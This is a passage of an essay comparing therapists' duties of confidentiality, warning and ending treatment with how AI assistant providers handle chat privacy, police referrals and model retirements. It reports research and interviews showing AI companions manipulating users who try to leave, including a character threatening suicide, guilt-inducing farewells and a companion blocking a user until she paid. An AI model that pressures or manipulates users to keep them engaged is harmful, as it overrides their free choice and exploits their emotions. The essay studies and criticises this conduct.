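When Denise and Paul separated in November, Paul's lawyer asked for her conversations with the assistant. If she had said the same things to a therapist, the therapist's duty of confidentiality and a legal privilege would have protected her. Her conversations with an assistant have weaker confidentiality protection and, so far, no comparable privilege.

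### What therapists promise

Standard 4.01 of the American Psychological Association's code calls protecting confidential information a "primary obligation", whatever medium holds it. Standard 4.05 allows psychologists to disclose information if the client consents. Without consent, they may do so only where the law requires it, or permits it for a valid purpose such as consulting a colleague, protecting someone from harm or collecting a fee. A psychologist collecting a fee may reveal only the minimum needed, which might be the dates of the sessions but not what the client said in them.

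Under standard 4.02, psychologists must discuss these limits with clients, along with the foreseeable uses of what they learn. They normally do this at the outset, and again if circumstances change. The timing matters because a client who hears in the third month that her therapist has to report child abuse can't take back what she has already said.

A court can still order a therapist to talk unless a privilege applies.

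### Why courts protect therapy

American federal courts have recognised a privilege for psychotherapy since the Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot and killed Ricky Allen, and his family sued. After the shooting, Redmond had about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker, Karen Beyer, and the family wanted Beyer's notes. Redmond and Beyer refused to hand them over. The trial judge told the jury it could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

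The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the notes were privileged. The majority reasoned that therapy depends on patients talking freely, and that the mere possibility of disclosure could stop them. It also reasoned that courts would lose little evidence, because patients would not make the damaging admissions without a privilege. The majority refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case, since patients have to know before they speak whether their words are protected.

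Justice Scalia, dissenting, said that the privilege would cause "occasional injustice" to people who could not prove a valid claim. He doubted that many patients think about lawsuits, and asked how therapy had thrived before the privilege existed. He also pointed out that people have always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and that no privilege covers a conversation with one's mother.

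### What protects a conversation with an assistant

HIPAA binds doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it usually doesn't cover what someone types into a general-purpose assistant. European users have broader rights under the GDPR, but it still lets companies comply with legal orders. The Stored Communications Act, an American law from 1986, restricts when certain companies may disclose their users' messages, but it is unclear whether it covers assistants. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026), the lawyer Kyla Lee sees a strong argument that Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches extends to chats with an AI. She adds that she knows of no appeal court that has directly decided the point, and that police could still get the chats with a judge's order.

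Most of the protection therefore comes from the provider's policy. OpenAI (2026) tells governments that it will disclose user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026. These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they exclude requests from private litigants such as Paul. His lawyer doesn't need to approach the provider anyway, because each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Denise could ask the judge to limit the request. She should not delete anything, because courts can punish anyone who expects a lawsuit and destroys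 evidence.

### What courts have ordered

Deleting a chat beforehand may not help either. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, including output from chats that users had deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The duty to keep new data ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, even though the users were not parties to the case. A court can therefore prevent a provider from keeping a sincere promise to delete conversations within 30 days.

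The best-known ruling on privilege came in February 2026, in the case of Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive facing fraud charges. He had used Claude to analyse his legal position after receiving a grand jury subpoena. According to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), the FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had created the documents to get legal advice and had shared them with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that the documents were protected neither by attorney-client privilege nor by the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. The judge's reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer, that the provider's terms allowed the company to share what users typed, and that no lawyer had told Heppner to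 use Claude. If one had, he added, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this remark as an invitation to lawyers.

Other courts have been more protective. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts Heppner's case with one in Michigan, where a litigant without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare. That court protected the material as work product and regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not as a person to whom the litigant had revealed anything. Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court also found a privilege for someone who had consulted ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. These rulings would not help Denise much, because all three cases concern people preparing for legal trouble, and in July she was writing about her marriage because she was unhappy.

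Chats are also being used in ordinary litigation. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases that had used them. That is probably a small fraction of the total, since many cases settle without anyone publishing the evidence.

### Should there be an AI privilege?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the law should change. In a July 2025 podcast interview, he said that people use ChatGPT as a therapist and that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of privacy the law gives to conversations with a human therapist.

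Some of the reasoning in *Jaffee* supports him. The majority extended the privilege to social workers partly because their clients often can't afford a psychiatrist, and many people who confide in an assistant can't afford a social worker. Fear of disclosure could stop a man in a custody fight from asking whether his drinking is a problem. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) make a similar argument about legal help, which AI tools could bring to people who would otherwise have none. They compare Heppner to a defendant who uses an AI translator, and think that person should not lose the privilege.

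Scalia's objections are stronger against an assistant than against a social worker, though. Hundreds of millions of people already use assistants without any privilege, so the claim that they would keep quiet without one looks doubtful. He also noted that social workers interview people for many purposes besides therapy, so they might have to tell a client during the conversation which parts were privileged. Denise's assistant would have to do the same when she moved from a spreadsheet to a complaint about Paul. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against Heppner by arguing that a system that answers is more like another party to the conversation than a notepad.

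A therapist's privilege belongs to the patient, but a provider could use a badly drafted privilege for AI conversations to hide its own conduct. OpenAI asked a federal court in California to seal the ChatGPT logs of a dead user whose victims are suing the company. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, apart from narrow redactions, and ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she considered ChatGPT's replies central to the case. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

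A privilege limited to conversations that the user marks as private in advance would avoid some of these problems. It would belong to the user alone, would not cover plans for a crime, and would not apply in a suit against the provider. In return, the provider would have to keep those conversations out of advertising, training and the rest of the assistant's memory. People would then know which conversations were protected, as the majority in *Jaffee* wanted. But the privilege would not protect people like Denise, who never decided to start confiding. Storing less would protect them more dependably than any privilege, because a court can't order anyone to produce a record that no longer exists.

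### The duty to protect other people

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

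In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they judge, or by the standards of their profession should have judged, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they may have to warn the victim, tell the police or do something else. The dissent argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably, so they would give too many warnings and confine too many patients, and that some people would avoid treatment. Some states now require therapists to act, and others only permit it. A warning also doesn't necessarily end the patient's privilege to keep what was said in therapy out of court. As *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege* explains, some federal courts let a therapist testify about a dangerous patient, but others hold that a duty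 to warn does not permit the therapist to testify.

Therapists have this duty because they know of a danger that the victim doesn't, and can often reduce it with little effort. The same reasoning applies to a provider whose staff have read a credible threat. But therapists hear threats in their ordinary work, whereas a provider learns of them only by monitoring everybody. If the legal duty began only when staff had read a threat, providers would have a reason not to look, but if it covered every threat they could have found, they would have to scan every conversation. No court has yet settled which rule, if either, applies.

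### What providers do now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the most detailed published process. Software scans conversations for signs of violence, and trained staff read what it flags in context and may close the account. If a case looks serious, others investigate it further. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time.

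OpenAI treats suicide differently. ChatGPT gives people who may harm themselves details of crisis services and encourages them to contact someone they trust. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's chats, but OpenAI may alert them to signs of acute distress. In April it also announced a feature that lets adults choose someone to receive such alerts about them. The alerts to parents may not work well yet. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes tests by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which these alerts almost never came, although simulated children seemed to be in crisis.

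OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular figures.

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. OpenAI told the FBI, and detectives matched the chats with messages he had sent her. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), which compares the case to *Tarasoff*, reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had owned no guns, according to the Korean news site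 iNews24 (2026). But he had a named victim, a plan and a deadline, and she didn't know about the threats. In many states, a therapist who heard this would have had to act.

A Brazilian case is harder to judge. After OpenAI passed information to the FBI, police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. Rijo reports that, according to the farmer's lawyer, investigators received only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they couldn't tell whether he had raised the subject himself or gone along with ChatGPT's suggestions. A provider that reports someone should send both sides of the conversation.

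Anthropic also reports users to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she shared with Claude. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such referrals in six weeks and says that Anthropic has published no threshold for either. A therapist who did not tell clients the threshold for reporting them would breach standard 4.02.

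### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented failure to report came before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees knew of the chats, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Radio Big Boy's *OpenAI Didn't Contact Police About Mass Shooter's Chatbot Conversations* (2026). Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the chats did not show an imminent risk of serious harm, and closed the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

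O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, wrote to a Canadian minister that staff had found no "credible and imminent planning" in June. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account. Van Rootselaar had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. Closing an account therefore did little to protect anyone, much as a therapist would do little by discharging a client who talks about shooting people and then telling nobody.

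We can't know whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. Israel National News reports that officers had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have added nothing, or it might have led them to keep guns away from her for longer. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and the province, survivors and families are suing for negligence.

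### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to report the account without knowing which of their many flagged users would go on to kill, though after such a case it seems obvious that they should have reported it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of them is planning serious violence in a given week. Suppose also that the software catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, and that staff then keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

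| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | About 900 million | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 810 | About 900,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept after staff review | 729 | About 9,000 | 7.5% |

Even after two fairly accurate checks, about 12 harmless people would still be flagged for each dangerous one. At five minutes per flagged user, staff would spend 75,000 hours a week reading, the full-time work of nearly 1,900 people.

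In general, the share of flagged users who are dangerous is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of users who are dangerous, *s* the proportion of them that the system catches, and *f* the proportion of harmless users it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, this is roughly *ps*/*f*. Catching every dangerous user instead of 90% would then raise the share by only about 11%, but cutting false flags to a tenth would raise it almost tenfold.

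OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months come to about 15 a week, far fewer than in this example, so its threshold must be much stricter. The company therefore reports fewer harmless people, but it probably also misses some dangerous ones. Outsiders can't work out how many without knowing what happened to the people it reported and to those it considered reporting but didn't.

Suicide is much more common than murder. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, then about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The same software would find 1.08 million of them and wrongly flag about 800,000 others, so most of the flags would be correct. But no police force could visit a million people a week, and most of those people will not attempt suicide.

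### When should a provider tell someone?

A false alarm can do serious harm. Futurism reported that critics of OpenAI's policy feared armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse, or pranksters would impersonate someone and type threats to get police sent to that person's home. People who expect to be reported may also stop mentioning violent thoughts, including the people who most need to talk about them. If Denise writes "I could kill him" after a bad phone call with Paul, she is almost certainly just angry, which a therapist would know from her voice or by asking.

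An assistant can ask too, and should normally do so first. It could ask whether she means it and whether she is safe, and suggest someone she could talk to. Staff should look at the conversation only if her answers are worrying. Reporting someone to the police is justified when they seem likely to cause death or serious injury soon and nothing milder would prevent it. A named victim, a plan or access to a weapon should count heavily, but requiring all of these would repeat the mistake of June 2025. The report should include enough context for officers to judge it and leave out the rest of the user's file, such as Irene's medication.

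Alerting family is gentler in some cases and more dangerous in others, because the person may be afraid of a parent or spouse, so it is best to let adults choose a contact in advance. The assistant should check from time to time that the choice still stands, since Denise might have named Paul in March but would surely prefer Lorraine by November. Before contacting a teenager's parents, a reviewer should consider whether they seem to be part of the trouble.

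### Staff, family and employers

People at the provider may see conversations for reasons other than an emergency. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access, through secure systems, and must keep what they read confidential. Therapists also discuss clients with colleagues, but standard 4.06 bars psychologists from identifying the client unless the client agrees or it can't be avoided. A provider could similarly hide names and account details from reviewers until the reviewers decide that someone needs help.

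Training is more like teaching from case histories. Under standard 4.07, psychologists may use a client's story in lectures or publications if they disguise the client, have written consent or have legal authorisation. Removing Denise's name would not disguise her well, since a bookkeeper in Toledo with a husband called Paul and a mother with dementia is easy to recognise. Conversations about health or family should therefore stay out of training unless the user specifically agrees to that use, even if a general setting allows it.

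At home, private information most often leaks through a shared screen or an unlocked phone. A separate password for sensitive memories would have protected Denise from Paul's curiosity better than any policy on government requests.

Employers may have more formal access. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) warns that others can reach chats through workplace tools, and on many business plans the employer controls the account and can export what staff have typed. If Denise had used her company's account, Greg might have been able to read her complaints about him. Karen Beyer and Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, worked for the same village, and the Supreme Court still protected their sessions. But standard 3.11 requires psychologists who see employees through an organisation to tell them beforehand who will have access to the information. An assistant on a work account should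 do the same when someone first turns from work to a private matter. It need only say, "Your employer may be able to read this conversation."

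## How should a relationship with an assistant end?

In December, Denise's provider is about to retire the model she has used all year, and she is thinking of closing her account. Either the therapist or the client can end therapy too, but the professional rules for ending it bind only the therapist.

### How therapists end treatment

Under standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists must end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. This stops a therapist from keeping a client on for the fee. Psychologists may also end therapy if the client, or someone the client has a relationship with, threatens or endangers them. Before ending therapy, they must provide pretermination counselling and suggest other therapists where appropriate, unless the client or an insurer makes this impossible,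 as when a client stops coming.

In pretermination counselling, therapist and client usually review what has changed, talk about how the client feels about stopping, and plan for likely difficulties, such as the first anniversary of a death. Therapy can end without the client's agreement. A psychologist who has treated a man's phobia for a year without result should stop even if the man wants to continue, but should explain why and give him the name of someone who offers a different treatment.

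Standard 3.12 requires psychologists to make reasonable efforts to plan for interruptions such as their own illness, death or retirement, or a client moving away or running out of money. Under Standard 10.09, psychologists who take a job with an employer must try to settle who will be responsible for their clients if the job ends, putting the clients' welfare first. Many therapists also write a professional will, which names a colleague to step in if they die or can no longer work. The colleague phones the clients, who might otherwise learn of a death by turning up to a locked office. The colleague also helps them find another therapist and takes charge of the records.

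There is some evidence that how counselling ends matters to clients. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, cite a qualitative study in which clients who had agreed to the ending felt prepared for it and found it natural. When the counsellor or circumstances forced the ending, clients felt less ready, and were disappointed and worried. Agreement may not explain the whole difference, because people are more likely to agree to stop when the counselling has worked. But giving notice takes little effort, and clients can't prepare without it.

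### From Replika to GPT-4o

Replika's users got no such preparation when the company removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Some called their companions "lobotomized", and some regarded the change as a death. In late March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February. Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that Soulmate's users organised digital funerals.

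The best-documented ending of this kind involves a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access at once. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying users. From September, though, ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

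*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, around the time GPT-4o was first withdrawn. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Another, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

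Lai also looked at why private grief became public protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), while the difference in expressions of grief was not statistically significant. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", just over half mentioned rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag, so the study can't show how many users grieved. It does suggest that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, which the company could have handled differently even if it was right to replace the model. Wu's larger collection, 61,846 posts up to March 2026, also contains complaints about how OpenAI managed the model, as well as doubts that its successors were adequate replacements.

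Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the empathy of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences among the three models were not significant (p = 0.115).

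Two other scores did change. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while advice safety, which means avoiding harmful advice and leaving some questions to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In the most worrying result, from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average crisis detection score dropped to 3.6 in its second and third replies. GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Some of the people who mourned GPT-4o may have been safer with its successors in a crisis.

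This doesn't show that the protesters imagined the change. The first author's company made the judge, and nobody had checked its scores against clinicians' ratings. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, while most ChatGPT users had moved to GPT-5.2. Their scripted users had no history with any of the models, and a client may miss their old therapist even if the new one is just as empathetic.

### A framework for endings

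Kelly and colleagues propose the term "AI discontinuation effects" for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when an AI that supports someone's mental health disappears or gets worse. They have purpose-built mental health tools mainly in mind, but note that many people use commercial chatbots in the same way. They distinguish four scenarios, according to whether the provider planned the ending and whether it told users beforehand. Replika's change and the two withdrawals of GPT-4o fit into the scheme like this:

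| | Users know in advance | Users don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Guided wind-down: GPT-4o in February 2026 | Silent discontinuation: Replika in February 2023, GPT-4o in August 2025 |
| Unplanned | Emergency closure with a warning, for example after a security breach | Abrupt loss, for example when a company fails overnight |

In any of these scenarios, users may lose access completely or suffer what Kelly and colleagues call functional degradation, in which the product still runs but its personality or responsiveness has changed substantially. Degradation can be harder to get over than losing access, because users can't tell whether the change is permanent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues closely read about 800 posts from Reddit forums on AI relationships and found that people who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user kept loading archived conversations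 into the system to bring a companion back, despite knowing that the fix wouldn't last, and wrote, "I'm addicted".

A provider should say plainly whether an old version is coming back. When OpenAI restored a model it had withdrawn in August 2025, many people were relieved, but they also learned that enough protest could bring a model back, which probably made the second withdrawal harder to accept.

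When there is time, Kelly and colleagues recommend tapering, in which the AI gradually hands tasks back to the user and responds less often, while the provider sends repeated reminders of the closing date. Otherwise, they recommend a short closure message that explains why the service is ending, describes distress as a normal reaction, recaps what the user has learned and lists other sources of help. People at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, would get a longer taper and, if possible, contact with a human. Providers would also tell everyone at the start that the service might end. This warning could make people less willing to engage, though Kelly and colleagues point out that fewer clients drop out of time-limited therapies than out of open-ended ones.

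Little of this has direct evidence behind it. Kelly and colleagues say that their model "remains to be validated", and they know of no scale designed to measure the effects of ending a mental health intervention. They also call for trials of tapering, referral and data export. Tapering suits a course of treatment with a goal. When a provider replaces a model, a better form of tapering would be to let people use the old and new versions side by side for a time. A provider could test this by giving some users two months of overlap and others two weeks, then comparing how they felt afterwards.

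Kelly and colleagues also argue that continued access may be better than even the best-planned ending. For OpenAI, that would have meant running GPT-4o indefinitely for those who wanted it. This would have cost money and, if Keeman and Keeman are right, left some vulnerable people with a model that is worse at noticing a crisis.

### Did the GPT-4o retirement meet the therapists' standard?

Standard 10.10 doesn't bind OpenAI, and most ChatGPT users were never in anything like therapy. But some relied on GPT-4o much as clients rely on a therapist, so the standard is a reasonable test of how the company treated them.

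The first requirement concerns the grounds for ending. OpenAI said that its newer models now had the warmth and creativity that GPT-4o's users had asked for, which is roughly to say that those users no longer needed the old model. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. Retiring a model for business reasons is not improper, since therapists also close practices for their own reasons. But 0.1% is still a lot of people, about 800,000 if the figure refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. Only paying users could still choose GPT-4o, so its share among those with a choice must have been higher.

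OpenAI could also have said that GPT-4o was harming some people. In 2025, as Wu notes, the company had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but the January announcement did not mention this. A therapist who thought treatment was making a client too dependent would normally say so, because the client could then take more care with the next therapist.

The provision about threats has no counterpart here, since no user had endangered OpenAI.

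OpenAI did poorly on pretermination counselling. It gave 15 days' notice, although Sam Altman had promised in August to give plenty. Someone who saw a therapist once a week would have had two more sessions in that time. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users", but it gave no advice to people who were attached to the model and suggested nobody they could talk to. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. Companies need time to rebuild their tools, but a therapist would give the most time to the clients who depended on the therapy most.

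OpenAI did better on alternatives. It pointed users to GPT-5.2 and to settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and it let them continue their old conversations with a newer model. They had also had six months to try the newer models while GPT-4o was still available. But the suggested alternatives were all OpenAI's own, and not all of them lasted. The company had named GPT-5.1 as one of the models that GPT-4o's users had helped shape, but retired it on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Software developers could still use GPT-4o directly, but Wu reports that the version closest to the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February.

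OpenAI could easily have provided most of what was missing. It could have given three months' notice, written to the heaviest users individually, stated that the model would not return, and let people choose their own last day within the three months. A company and its users can't agree on an ending as a therapist and client can, but choosing a date would have given people back a little of the control that Lai's protesters said they had lost. Denise's provider could do the same for her in December, and show her how the new model would have answered some of her old questions.

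### Companions that resist being left

A client can leave therapy at any time without giving a reason. The therapist may suggest a last session but can't insist on one. Leaving an AI can be harder. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that some Replika users felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion when they deleted their account or stopped using it, and that some companions made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

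For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman wanted to break up with a character on Character.AI, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. This frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person. Another woman told her Replika companion that she was going to delete the app, and its farewell made her doubt her decision. A third said that her AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments, and that winning him back used up her free messages, after which she had to pay.

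General-purpose assistants can behave like this too. When a student who had ChatGPT as a partner mentioned being tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would "stop talking to me altogether" when his life improved. Chen and Hiniker's sample is too small to show how common such replies are, and the suicide threat came from a character that another user had modelled on someone with a mental illness. But a provider can't excuse the threat by saying it was in character, because the woman was trying to leave the story.

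De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companion apps try to stop users from leaving. They had a language model play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Most often the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies it said that it would suffer, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The researchers found no such replies on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation. This suggests that companies can avoid the behaviour if they want to.

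The researchers then tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell.

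People who kept talking after a manipulative farewell did so out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a companion that had just claimed to be holding them by the arm. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it. A company that measured only conversation length would count these farewells as a success.

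The participants had known the companion for 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how someone would react after a year. De Freitas and colleagues also deliberately left out general-purpose assistants. Still, the resulting norm is simple enough for any product to follow. When a user says goodbye, the assistant should say goodbye too, adding something only if the user would want to know it. For example, if Denise is closing her account and the assistant has been reminding her about Irene's tablets, it should tell her that the reminders will stop. It can say "Before you go" because the information is for her benefit, but it should give the information at once instead of hinting at it.

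### Should an assistant ever propose an ending?

Therapists have to propose an ending when the client no longer needs them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed AI companions that do the same. A companion might suggest ending the relationship after a socially anxious user has got in touch with a friend, and tell the user that "the things you practiced here" will leave with them. The designers were struck that Reddit users who had ended things themselves seemed readier to move on than people whose companion had changed without their consent. It is plausible that choosing to end the relationship helped, and this fits the findings from counselling. But people who decide to leave were probably readier to begin with, and some of them still posted about feeling broken afterwards.

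The cloud makes sense for a product that people use to practise social skills, because they can tell when they have succeeded, but it would be a mistake in a general-purpose assistant. Denise would lose her household budget and the list of Irene's medication because she had finally rung Lorraine, and she might learn to keep good news to herself. A provider could also abuse the idea by telling users who cost too much to serve that they had outgrown the product. Therapists end treatment once it has worked because continuing would waste the client's time and money, but using an assistant for ten minutes a week wastes very little of either.

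An assistant can propose smaller endings. If Denise and her brother settle who pays for Irene's care, it could ask Denise whether to stop bringing the subject up. A couple of times a year, it could also ask whether she still wants to use it for all the same things, much as a therapist and client review their goals. It should also let individual conversations end. Chen and Hiniker found that companions finished nearly every reply with another question, which leaves the user to end every conversation.

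The closest counterpart to ending therapy because of a threat is a feature that Anthropic introduced in August 2025. It lets some Claude models end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. The user keeps access and can start a new conversation, which seems about right because no therapist is in danger.

### What happens to the memory?

When therapy ends, the client takes away what they have learned, and the therapist keeps a record for some years. When someone leaves an assistant, the provider has to decide what to do with a much larger record, and the user may want a copy.

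The GDPR gives people in Europe a right to receive the personal data they have provided, in a format that another service can read. This right probably doesn't cover what a company has inferred about them, which could include the profile its software has put together. A useful export would include the profile anyway, in plain words. Kelly and colleagues also suggest a short summary of the user's goals, the skills they have practised and a plan for coping with a relapse. Denise might want the medication list, the budget and a note of what got her through the worst nights.

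Kelly and colleagues think that an exported history could comfort people after an ending. But old conversations seem to have prolonged the distress of the Reddit user who kept loading them into the system. Since a provider can't know which effect an export will have, it should make exporting easy and let users decide whether to do it.

Some people want to move their companion to another service. One Reddit user managed to "partially 'reincarnate' her on Gemini". A transfer moves the saved memories but not the companion's manner, which comes from the model. An OpenAI developer quoted in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* explained that a model's personality shifts with each training run because of random factors, so the company couldn't train another GPT-4o if it tried. Providers should explain this when they offer to transfer someone's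 memories, or people will expect the new model to be the old one.

A transfer can also carry over too much. If Denise moved her whole file to a rival service, the new assistant would start with the entry about her marriage and her request for no more suggestions about counsellors. A therapist who refers a client elsewhere gets the client's consent and sends what the next therapist needs. A new assistant should likewise show Denise each imported entry and use only those she accepts.

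If a user leaves without moving to another assistant, the provider should delete the assistant's memory of her and her chats after a short period in which she can change her mind. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants logged back in to Replika several years after deciding to leave, and her companion said, "I've missed you." Her chat history was still there. For accounts that people abandon without closing, the provider could write after a year, offer a download of the memory and chats, and delete them if nobody answers a second message.

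Providers also need an equivalent of the professional will, because companies fail and change hands. It would name who looks after users' records if the company closes, set aside enough money for users to keep exporting their records for a few months, and forbid a buyer from using the memories for anything new without each user's consent.

Denise can't delete anything yet, because Paul's lawyer has asked for her conversations. Until the case is over, her provider could let her lock the file so that no model reads it and nobody changes it. She could delete it once her lawyer says she may.

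## When may care for users override what they want?

Denise may close her account even if she would be better off keeping it. In July she asked the assistant to stop suggesting that she call Lorraine or see a counsellor, and it did, though her choice was probably worse for her. A therapist would also have respected her answer, but would probably have raised the subject again when things got worse.

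### What therapists may override

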